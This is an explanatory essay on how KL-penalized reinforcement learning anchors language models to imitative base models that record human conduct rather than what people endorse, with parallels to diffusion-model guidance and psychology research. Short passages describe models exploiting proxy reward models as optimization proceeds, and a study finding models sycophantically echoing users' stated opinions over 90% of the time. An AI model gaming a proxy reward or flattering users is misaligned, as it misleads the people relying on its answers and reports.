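# Behavioral priors that encode what people do rather than what they endorse

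## Imitation, reward and the penalty that ties them together

A behavioral prior is a policy that a machine has learned by imitating recorded human behavior or writing, and that its developers use as the starting point for further training. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action, or each piece of text, in each situation. The language models behind today's chatbots are the most familiar case. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote. They then adjust it by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make high-scoring outputs more probable, and they commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the adjusted model moves away from the imitative one. The penalty keeps the model near what people typically do and write. But people don't always approve of what they typically do, and most of the hard questions about this method come from that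 difference.

### Learning a policy from text

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training shifts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really came next get more probability. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the quantity to minimize is

$$-\log p_\theta(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

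where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. Nothing in this expression depends on whether the text is true, kind or well advised. As Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out, the objective rewards imitation of whatever the training text contains, and internet text contains insults, private information and a great many falsehoods.

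Researchers call the result a base model. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so it is already a policy, though an odd one to talk to. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (revised September 2026), Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained as an assistant, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

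Lambert describes the classic recipe for turning the first kind of model into the second as three steps, with rough sizes for each. First, developers fine-tune the base model on about 10,000 example answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers on about 100,000 prompts and use them to train a reward model, a network that outputs a single number for how much people would like an answer. Finally, they run reinforcement learning on another 100,000 or so prompts. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

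### Why not simply maximize the reward?

One reason is that the reward is usually a stand-in for what developers want. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard evidence, a 2023 controlled study by Gao and colleagues. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the learned reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, rose and then fell. Optimization also makes the problem worse because it changes the model's answers, so the reward model scores answers that are less and less like the ones people compared.

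The other reason would hold even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that expected reward is an average over outputs, so moving probability from a lower-scoring output to the top-scoring one always raises it. Maximizing expected reward therefore puts all the probability on the best output (or shares it among outputs that tie for best). They call this distribution collapse, and cite cases from translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which maximizing reward made text less fluent and less varied.

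Collapse onto the highest-reward output may not be a fault when a question has one right answer. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for it in tasks like translation, but they reply that a full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. The second reply seems weaker, since the most likely output and the highest-reward output needn't be the same. But the case for collapse depends on a trustworthy reward. If the reward is only a proxy, the model collapses onto the output that the proxy overrates most.

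### Measuring the distance

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from a fixed reference policy, and the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take someone who has left an email unanswered for four days and is finally writing back. Suppose that in some large pile of recorded emails, nine such replies in ten open with "Sorry, only just saw this", which is untrue, and one in ten opens with "Sorry, I kept putting this off". (The figures are invented.) A model that imitates the pile perfectly has $\pi_0 = (0.9,\, 0.1)$. Further training now moves it to an even split, $\pi = (0.5,\, 0.5)$. The divergence is

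$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two policies changes the answer to 0.37 nats, so the order matters. The penalty in language-model training nearly always puts the trained policy first, as in the formula above, a direction that researchers call reverse KL. A policy that always makes the excuse is $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$ nats from the reference, while one that always makes the admission is $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ nats away, about 22 times as far. *ARMOR* (2026) makes the general point that reverse KL penalizes a policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but hardly at all for dropping outputs the reference would have produced. In its experiments, a heavier penalty sharply reduced the reverse divergence, while the divergence in the other direction shrank much more slowly.

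### The objective and its optimum

Put the reward and the penalty together and the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that developers choose. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. "KL-anchoring" is a convenient name for this kind of training.

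The best possible policy has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Write both terms as one sum over outputs:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. So let $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be its sum, and define

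$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting gives $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

This $\pi^*$ is the tilted distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward and then rescales the results. In the email case, suppose the admission earns one unit more reward than the excuse. The admission's share rises from 10% to 11% with $\beta = 10$, to 23% with $\beta = 1$, and to 45% with $\beta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the excuse almost disappears. If the two openings earn the same reward, perhaps because no rater can tell that the excuse is false, the optimum is the same as the reference policy, with nine excuses in ten, at every value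 of $\beta$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an output with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability however large its reward.

Real training only approximates this optimum, since nobody can list every possible text, and it may not even optimize the stated objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined how common software estimates the penalty from samples. The usual implementation of GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, moves the parameters in a direction that does not on average match the stated objective. In another setup they tested, the penalty's effect on the update averages out to zero, so a run with a substantial nominal $\beta$ should behave like a run with no penalty. The formula is therefore best read as a description of what designers intend.

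### The Bayesian reading

The tilted distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the weight of the evidence and rescales. Korbak and colleagues argue that the match is exact, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If each text counts as "optimal" with probability $e^{r(y)}$, which requires that the reward is never above zero, then the probability of a text, given that it is optimal, is $\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)}/Z$. This is the optimum above with $\beta = 1$; other values of $\beta$ just rescale the reward. If $r(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the ideal policy writes what the reference model would write, given that the result is inoffensive. Training with the penalty is therefore a way to approximate the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference.

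On this reading, the penalty does more than stabilize training, and developers can ask what distribution they want before asking how to reach it. Korbak and colleagues admit that this view helps little with practical choices such as hyperparameters and doesn't explain some regularities in real training runs.

A further gap, more important here, is that $\pi_0(y)$ expresses how often people write $y$, while a prior in ordinary Bayesian inference expresses how plausible each hypothesis is before the evidence comes in. Treating $\pi_0(y)$ as a prior over which reply is *good* assumes that common replies are more likely to be good. That assumption is bad for the late email, though it is sometimes fine. For example, most sentences that people write are grammatical, and the prior should override a reward model that gives gibberish the highest score.

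Two words will help to keep this straight. Conduct is what people in fact do. Endorsement is what people approve of on reflection, whether or not they do it. Writing "only just saw this" on day four is conduct. Plenty of people who write it would agree, if asked, that the honest version is better, and would rather receive the honest version themselves; that is endorsement. The claim to examine is that the prior in this formula is a record of conduct. Under the penalty, a policy pays for moving away from what people do, and it pays by the same rule whether the move is toward something worse or toward something people would endorse. (The record is an untidy one, since people also write down their ideals, and many developers measure the penalty from a model that has already had some training as an assistant.)

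### With the penalty and without it

The formula describes much of current practice in training on human preferences. Lambert calls the KL penalty the most common change to the plain reward objective, and Shah and colleagues call it ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models. Lambert also notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training, so we can only infer from open recipes that the formula describes how the most widely used assistants are trained.

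Recipes for reasoning models are more divided over the KL penalty. These models train on problems with checkable answers, so there is no learned reward model to exploit, and some researchers have concluded that the penalty does more harm than good. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that some recent methods omit it to allow larger shifts in the policy, while other work finds that a carefully designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. The objective in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) has no KL term. It clips each update to limit how far the policy moves from its own recent version, but it includes no comparison with the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps the penalty and measures it from the frozen starting model. None of these papers counts how many recipes use the penalty, so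 it is hard to say which practice is more common.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) gives the clearest account of the trade-off. The penalty for using a token grows without limit as its probability under the reference model approaches zero, which discourages the rare tokens that a new way of reasoning would have to start with. In the paper's comparison, the model trained without the penalty improved more on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the model trained with it kept its factual accuracy and its calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right).

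*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model in training. Other researchers had argued for dropping the penalty because models naturally drift a long way during training on long chains of reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* replies that this argument mostly applies to raw base models. If each stage between resets reached its optimum, it would multiply the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ stages would be equivalent to a single stage with the penalty weight cut to $\beta/k$. After enough resets, the original imitative model would therefore restrain the policy very little.

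Even without the penalty, however, the policy may stay close to the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL term. Reinforcement learning reached the same skill on the new task as supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, but it shifted the model much less and lost much less of its earlier ability. The cause appears to be that the model learns from its own samples. Of four training methods compared on the science questions, only the two that used the model's own outputs, rather than outside data, kept it close to the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the low forgetting in reinforcement learning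 to the use of the model's own samples, not to the KL term.

"Close" here means closer than supervised fine-tuning, which is a weaker claim than a bound. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how the pattern behaves in frontier-scale models, and others report drift in long reasoning runs, which is a reason for caution.

Their theorem still helps show what happens to the prior when the penalty is removed. With a pass-or-fail reward, and under some idealizing conditions, unpenalized training converges on the perfectly scoring policy nearest to the starting model in KL divergence. If the model can represent any distribution, that policy is the starting model restricted to the outputs that pass, with their relative frequencies unchanged. The tilted distribution approaches the same policy as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Suppose a checker gives 1 to any late reply that contains an apology. Both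 openings pass, so the trained model still makes the excuse nine times for every admission.

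## Why a typical image is a success and typical conduct may not be

Image generators use almost the same formula as KL-anchoring, and their pull toward typical examples is mostly welcome. A generator that stays close to the many photographs it learned from makes pictures that look like photographs, which is usually what its users asked for. Since the mathematics is nearly the same, if the pull is less welcome in an agent, the reason must be that people want something different from an agent than from a picture.

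### Steering a picture toward a description

Most image generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to training images in stages until nothing recognizable remains, and train a network to predict the noise at each stage. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often in about 20 steps. The noise prediction, reversed and rescaled, gives the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image more probable, written $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. If the network has learned perfectly, the finished pictures are random draws from $p(x)$, the distribution of the training images.

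A random draw could show anything, though, and the user wants a picture that fits a description $y$, such as "a dog". By Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid y)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so the direction toward probable dog pictures is the sum of two directions:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x).$$

The second term can come from a classifier, a network that estimates how probable a description is for a given image. Classifier guidance multiplies this term by a number $s$, which the user can set, and adds the result at every step. The combined direction is the gradient of $\log\left[p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s\right]$. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes the expression in brackets as the density that the method is meant to sample from.

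This is the tilted distribution again, with $p(x)$ as the reference policy, $\log p(y \mid x)$ as the reward and $1/s$ as $\beta$. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $p(y \mid x)^s$, and strong guidance corresponds to a weak KL penalty. *REPA-G* (2026) comes even closer to the reward form. Its target is $p(x)$ times the exponential of a weighted similarity between an image's visual features and those of a chosen picture.

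Suppose the classifier gives "a dog" a probability of 0.9 for a clear picture of a dog and 0.3 for a picture of a dog half hidden by a sofa, and that the two kinds of picture are equally common. With $s = 1$, which is plain Bayes' rule, the clear picture turns up three times as often as the half-hidden one. The ratio rises to nine with $s = 2$ and to about 2,200 with $s = 7$.

Suppose the classifier also gives 0.999 to a tangle of fur and eyes that is a billion times rarer than the clear picture. At $s = 7$, the tangle's probability relative to the clear picture only about doubles, and it would take $s \approx 200$ to make the two equally likely. The prior outweighs the reward here partly because the reward has a ceiling. It is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't exceed zero, and the tangle can score only slightly higher than a good picture. The reward models used for text generally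 have no such ceiling.

Most text-to-image systems now do without the separate classifier. Ho and Salimans proposed the replacement, classifier-free guidance, in 2022. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains it, developers randomly drop the description during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. At sampling time the program computes both predictions and extrapolates from the one without the description, $\epsilon(x)$, through the one with it, $\epsilon(x, y)$:

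$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x, y) - \epsilon(x)\big].$$

The implied target is $p(x \mid y)^s\, p(x)^{1-s}$. By Bayes' rule, this equals $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s$ times a constant, which is the same target as before.

However, the generated images don't follow that target exactly. The program works on noisy images, and adding noise blurs the probabilities of neighboring images. Guidance raises these blurred probabilities to a power, while an exact method would raise the clean ones to a power and then blur. The order matters, just as averaging 0.2 and 0.8 and then squaring gives 0.25, while squaring first and then averaging gives 0.34. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that two standard samplers produce different distributions under the same guidance, and that neither matches the target. It describes guidance as alternating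 between removing noise and sharpening. *What does guidance do?* (2024) proves the mismatch in simple cases, and *REPA-G* notes that classifier guidance misses the target too.

According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), stronger guidance makes pictures fit their descriptions better, but it often reduces their variety and oversaturates their colors. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) summarizes a possible explanation from Chidambaram and colleagues, who analyzed one-dimensional distributions and found that heavy guidance pushes samples to the edges of the conditional distribution. With enough guidance, even a small error in the network's estimates can push samples well outside the range of real examples. An over-guided picture is therefore a mild version of what happens when a policy is optimized for a reward with too little constraint, except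 that the user can see the damage at once and reduce the guidance.

### A measure that rewards being ordinary

Researchers judge image generators largely by how well their output resembles real images. The standard yardstick is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through a recognition network called Inception, which turns each image into a list of numbers describing its visual features. It then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those numbers across the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

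$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better, and a generator reaches the best possible value, zero, when its pictures' features have the same average and spread as those of the real ones. Pictures prettier than the real ones would raise the FID if their features differed. A generator that made only the most ordinary picture would also do poorly, because identical pictures have no spread. To get a low FID, a generator has to produce unusual pictures about as often as they occur in the real set.

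Guidance can bring a generator closer to this goal. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that DiT-XL/2, a generator that makes pictures of a requested category, had an FID of 9.62 without guidance ($s = 1$) and 2.27 with $s = 1.5$. If the network had learned the real distribution perfectly, guidance could only have made the match worse. Presumably the unguided network gives too much probability to malformed pictures, and moderate guidance removes many of them.

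More typical images also seem to be better liked, at least over the range researchers usually compare. Kim (2026), in *Toward the Frontiers of Reliable Diffusion Sampling via Adversarial Sinkhorn Attention Guidance*, tested four guidance methods on SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model. Their FIDs ran from 28.15 down to 23.30. Their scores on ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer, rose in the same order, from 0.415 to 0.459. Three of the methods also kept that order on a second model. The comparison is small and Kim's own method won, but the results fit the idea that what people dislike in generated pictures is mostly that they don't look real.

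For text, the rough counterpart to FID is prediction loss, which developers use to train and judge base models. It would be a perverse final grade for an assistant, because on the invented pile of late emails the best score would go to a model that made the false excuse nine times in ten. Developers instead grade assistants on preference or correctness, and no standard measure sets average human conduct as an assistant's target.

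### Grace, Soares and the most face-like image

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that human value is fragile, meaning that if a description of what people want left out just one component, a powerful machine pursuing the rest could produce a worthless future. For example, a machine whose goals didn't account for boredom might repeat one otherwise perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this shows what happens when a component is missing entirely, but gives little evidence about the smaller errors a system makes when it learns from a lot of data. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, human faces would also be fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs do include noses.

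Grace illustrated the point with eight unselected faces from a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, though she admitted she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. She suggested that adults leave out boredom when listing human values from memory, just as children leave out the nose when drawing a face from memory. A learning system makes neither mistake. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

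Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, granted that an AI can figure out what a face is. But he objected that if someone asked such a system for the most face-like image possible, the result would not look human.

"Most face-like" can mean the most ordinary face or the image that a face detector rates highest, and some of the argument that followed came from confusing the two. A face generator does produce a normal face when given its single most probable input. Soares's argument concerns the second meaning, because an agent with a goal looks for whatever rates highest on that goal. Its measure of success therefore has to stay reliable on strange inputs missing from the training data.

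A defender of diffusion models replied that they draw samples from the distribution of realistic images that fit a description, rather than searching for the image that fits it best. Older programs such as DeepDream, which altered a picture to activate a recognition network as strongly as possible, did produce monsters. A diffusion model can too if the user turns the guidance up far enough, but the defender regarded that as a bad setting rather than a flaw in the method. More computing power and training data make the pictures more realistic, so on this view the failure to fear from a more capable system is a perfectly realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when the user asked for a happy child.

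The defender had moderate values of $s$ in mind, where the prior strongly influences the result, while Soares's case is the limit of very large $s$, where only the classifier matters among images to which the prior gives any probability. The defender seems to be right about how image generators work. But the reply assumes that staying close to $p(x)$ is good, and for an agent the corresponding distribution is the probability that a person would take a given action in a given situation.

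A critic argued that an agent that only samples from the distribution of human actions can be faster and cheaper than people, but will never come up with a plan that no person would have thought of, and will make the mistakes that people make. Developers could get past those limits by adding a reward and using the human distribution to restrain the agent, as in quantilizers, which limit how selectively an agent may choose among human-like actions. But then the agent is optimizing again, and developers have to worry about its reward as before.

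The defender answered that a planner could learn from plans simulated in its own model of the world instead of from human records, and so discover things that people never tried. That would remove the limit, but also whatever safety came from resembling people, since a distribution of simulated plans is no longer a behavioral prior.

Another participant made the trade-off more explicit. Guidance gives up some quality for typicality, which does little harm when the goal is a face, because faces are common in the training images. But the participant predicted that if developers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except those containing faces, and then guided it toward faces, good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. This is only a prediction, but it fits the formula, in which a prior probability of zero stays zero. The participant also thought that most good futures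 would look strange to us now, so an agent held close to familiar plans would have trouble reaching them.

### What the examples are examples of

Grace's central observation, that learning systems capture complicated things from examples without anyone listing the parts, has held up well. But the comparison with faces depends on the training data containing only successes. Every photographed face, however plain, tired or badly lit, is fully a face, so a generator that copies the collection faithfully can't go far wrong.

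Recorded actions are different because an action can be real and human and still be bad. Nobody has a collection of good actions like photographers' collections of faces. The available records are mostly of conduct, with some written ideals mixed in. A model that learns conduct as accurately as image generators learn faces will learn people's excuses as accurately as their apologies. To get values from the same process, as Grace hopes, developers would need examples of what people endorse, or a reliable way to pick out the endorsed examples.

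Good plans are also harder to recognize than good faces. Almost anyone can see at a glance that a face has gone wrong, but a plan can look excellent to reviewers and turn out badly years later. A system trained on their judgments would learn to produce plans that look excellent. Errors in conduct can also do more harm. A neon green face harms no one, and developers can fix a generator that makes one bad face in a million. The same error rate may be unacceptable in an agent that can do serious damage with a single action.

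### Pictures that should be better than typical, and behavior that should not

The contrast between pictures and conduct is only partial, because many people who use image generators want something better than the average photograph, which is badly composed. Hobbyists and companies tune image models toward more attractive output, and researchers score them with models of human preference. For some of his tests, Kim reports only preference scores and measures of how well the picture fits the text, with no FID. Comparing output with real photographs also makes less sense when the user wants a picture of something imaginary, such as a dragon.

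Stereotypes are a more serious case. *Diffusion Mental Averages*, by Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, presents a method for showing what a diffusion model treats as typical of a word. The method starts from 1,000 random noise patterns and, during the early steps of generation, adjusts each one so that the network's internal representation of it moves toward the average of all the representations. The patterns converge on one sharp picture. The paper applies the method to words including "doctor", "firefighter" and "marriage", and proposes it as a way to expose biases in a model and its training data. If the typical doctor turns out to be a man, that may accurately summarize the training images, but many users will still object to getting a man nearly every time.

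Guidance can make this worse. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women in white coats, but people have captioned 60% of the men and 40% of the women as doctors. (These figures are invented too.) With $s = 1$, 60% of the generated doctors are men. With $s = 7$, the setting Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues used in their experiments, the target distribution has about 94% men. The jump from 60% to 94% is a departure from what is typical, and a closer match to the data would correct it. The 60% is typical of the data, so a model with a perfect FID would still reproduce it. Anyone who objects to that figure wants pictures that people would endorse rather than pictures that match the record, and people ask the same of an assistant.

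Some models of behavior, however, should be typical, faults included. A company that tests a self-driving car in simulation needs simulated drivers who brake late and forget to signal about as often as real drivers do. If every simulated driver were careful, the car would look safer than it is. Similarly, a chess program meant to play like a human club player has to blunder like one. For these uses, a model trained purely to imitate is the right tool, and something like FID for behavior would be a sensible way to grade it.

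Whether typicality is the goal depends on the task, not the medium. The same model of human driving can be excellent for simulating traffic but unacceptable for driving a real car, where late braking is a defect. Assistants have to handle both kinds of task, sometimes in one conversation. A tenant might ask how a landlord is likely to react to a complaint, which calls for an accurate picture of how landlords behave, and then ask for help writing the complaint, which calls for a good letter. The KL penalty applies the same rule to both answers.

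## What human text records: conduct, ideals and depictions

The late-email example assumed that people do one thing and approve of another. Psychologists have measured such gaps for decades, mostly by asking people what they intend to do and then checking whether they do it. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time. *The Development of a Comprehensive Intention-Behavior Gap Scale* treats the usual figure for the correlation between intention and behavior, 0.53, as an average over many kinds of behavior. Squaring it gives 0.28, so differences in intention account for about 28% of the variation in behavior.

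The correlation between intentions and behavior may overstate the effect of intentions, because habit can shape both what people plan and what they do. Webb and Sheeran, in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, avoided this problem by pooling 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behavior by only 0.36.

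Intention is an imperfect measure of endorsement, since people also intend to do things they disapprove of. But much of this research concerns behaviors such as exercise and smoking, where people usually approve of what they intend to do. The results make it harder to infer people's values from their behavior. Muni, Derman and colleagues point out in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* that standard methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator acts to maximize expected return, which findings in behavioral economics contradict.

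### Pressure, obedience and lies

Pressure from a group widens the gap between what people endorse and what they do. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The rest of the group worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students in Asch's 1956 report went along with the group on about 37% of those trials, while people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. Bond and Smith pooled 133 such studies in 1996 and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. But when Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland, they reported in 2023 that their 210 participants still conformed 33% of the time, or 25% when correct answers earned money.

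In Stanley Milgram's first obedience study, from 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another man what looked like increasingly severe electric shocks. Twenty-six continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. Milgram later described the procedure to 110 other people, and all of them predicted that they would stop before the end. Although the two groups were different people, the results show a stark contrast between what people do and what they believe they would do.

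Later researchers have mostly run milder versions. Burger (2009) stopped the procedure at 150 volts, for ethical reasons, and found 70% of participants ready to go on, against 82.5% at the same point in a comparable Milgram experiment. In Poland, Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a shorter row of ten buttons, and 72 of 80 people pressed the last one. Milgram's records also suggest that many of his participants doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed in them were more likely to refuse. So the 65% probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request. Asch and Milgram also designed their experiments to put people under unusual pressure, so their figures aren't estimates of how often people behave this way in ordinary life.

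Diary studies of lying come closer to that. DePaulo and colleagues (1996) had 77 students and 70 other adults write down every lie they told for a week. The students reported about two a day and the others about one. These averages hide a very uneven distribution. When Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults about the previous 24 hours, the average was 1.65 lies, but 60% of them reported none, and about 5% of them had told half of all the lies. (People who lie may of course lie about that too.)

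*Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reproduces figures from a 2020 study by Bear and colleagues, who asked people about the average and ideal amounts of various things. Participants guessed that an average person tells 9.57 lies a week, and they put the ideal at 1.17. They thought that 33% of high-school students cheat on exams and put the ideal at about 2%. People evidently know that typical conduct falls well short of what they endorse, and their ideals don't always require perfection.

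### People also endorse wrongs

Developers should not simply replace conduct with endorsement, because people can endorse things that are wrong. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people; in 2021, 94% did. An assistant that accurately reflected what Americans endorsed in 1958 would have advised against interracial marriage.

Including the words "on reflection" in the definition of endorsement helps a little, since some of the other 96% might have changed their minds if they had thought harder. But it doesn't help enough, because people can defend a wrong view carefully and at length, as slaveholders did with slavery. People who have reflected for years still disagree about euthanasia, eating meat and whether to lie to a dying relative, so on many questions there is no single endorsed answer for a model to learn.

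People sometimes behave better than the policies they endorse. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Chinese people. They stopped at 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask the businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no. A machine that imitated what the clerks did would have treated the couple much better than one that followed the businesses' stated policy.

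Shifting a model from what people do toward what they endorse should count as an improvement only where people's considered standards are better than their habits. That is true of replying late to emails, and probably of most everyday lying, cheating and carelessness. This criterion doesn't settle what a model should do where the standards themselves are bad.

### Doing, advising and depicting

The claim that a behavioral prior records conduct is nearly true for driving logs or robot demonstrations, but it needs correcting for language models because most text isn't a log of what people did.

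Some text is itself conduct, such as an email, a posted insult or a bug committed to a code repository, and a model that imitates such text is imitating the act. Other text, such as advice columns, sermons, codes of ethics and letters to the editor, sets out what people should do, and its authors don't always meet those standards. A third kind depicts things its author may never have done and may not approve of, such as the poisonings in a crime novel. Many texts mix these kinds. A memoir, for example, might depict the author's conduct, leave out the worst of it, and draw a moral.

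How often something is depicted can differ greatly from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) found that "murdered" appears several times as often as "blinked" in a large collection of web text, because people rarely mention blinking. They called this problem reporting bias. News coverage is similarly skewed. Our World in Data, a research publication, compared American causes of death with newspaper coverage of them in 2019. Heart disease accounted for about 30% of the deaths it considered but only 2–3% of the coverage, while terrorism, homicide and suicide received more than two-thirds of the coverage.

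So text contains far more murder than life does, and also far more moral advice. A base model learns all of it, and uses the surrounding words to work out which kind of text it is continuing. A prompt that looks like an advice column will tend to get advice, and one that looks like the fortieth comment in an angry thread will tend to get anger. (Models also learn whole characters this way, which matters for how faults spread.)

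This mixture supports an argument for KL-anchoring. If web text already reflects many human values, further training only has to adjust the base model, and the reward model only has to be reliable on text that resembles web text. The argument is plausible, but how far it holds depends on which faults a base model has and how strong they are, and the evidence differs for each fault.

### The faults that researchers have measured

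**Falsehoods.** TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as one about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, a version of the base model GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, as one would expect if they were better at imitating what people commonly write. Scores were low partly because Lin and colleagues selected many questions that GPT-3 had got wrong.

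The trend with size did not last. In 2023 Meta tested its Llama 2 models on the same questions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 33% for the smallest base model to 50% for the largest. For the chat versions of those two models it was 57% and 64%. Newer scores are harder to interpret because the questions have been public for years and are probably in training data. In 2025 Turner and Kurzeja showed that simple rules could get about 80% on a multiple-choice version without using the question. So it is unclear how readily the largest current base models repeat misconceptions.

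Chen and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a GPT-3 model trained further on public code but not on human preferences. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it was clean, and the difference grew with the size of the model. Codex could evidently write the better version, but it wrote the worse one because bad code is usually followed by more bad code.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to complete passages of real Java programs at points where the original programmers had made a mistake. The models were about as likely to write a bug as correct code. GPT-4, which is instruction-tuned, completed 12% of these passages correctly, compared with 30% of ordinary ones. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44% were identical to the original mistake. The models may have memorized some of these from public repositories, which would be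 literal imitation. But GPT-4 may also have done worse on the passages where programmers had made mistakes because those passages are harder.

**Agreeing with the user.** Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) gave models a short biography of a user, including the user's opinions, followed by a question from the user related to those opinions. The largest model's answers matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about research on language. This tendency, known as sycophancy, was about as strong before preference training as after it, which suggests that it comes from the training text.

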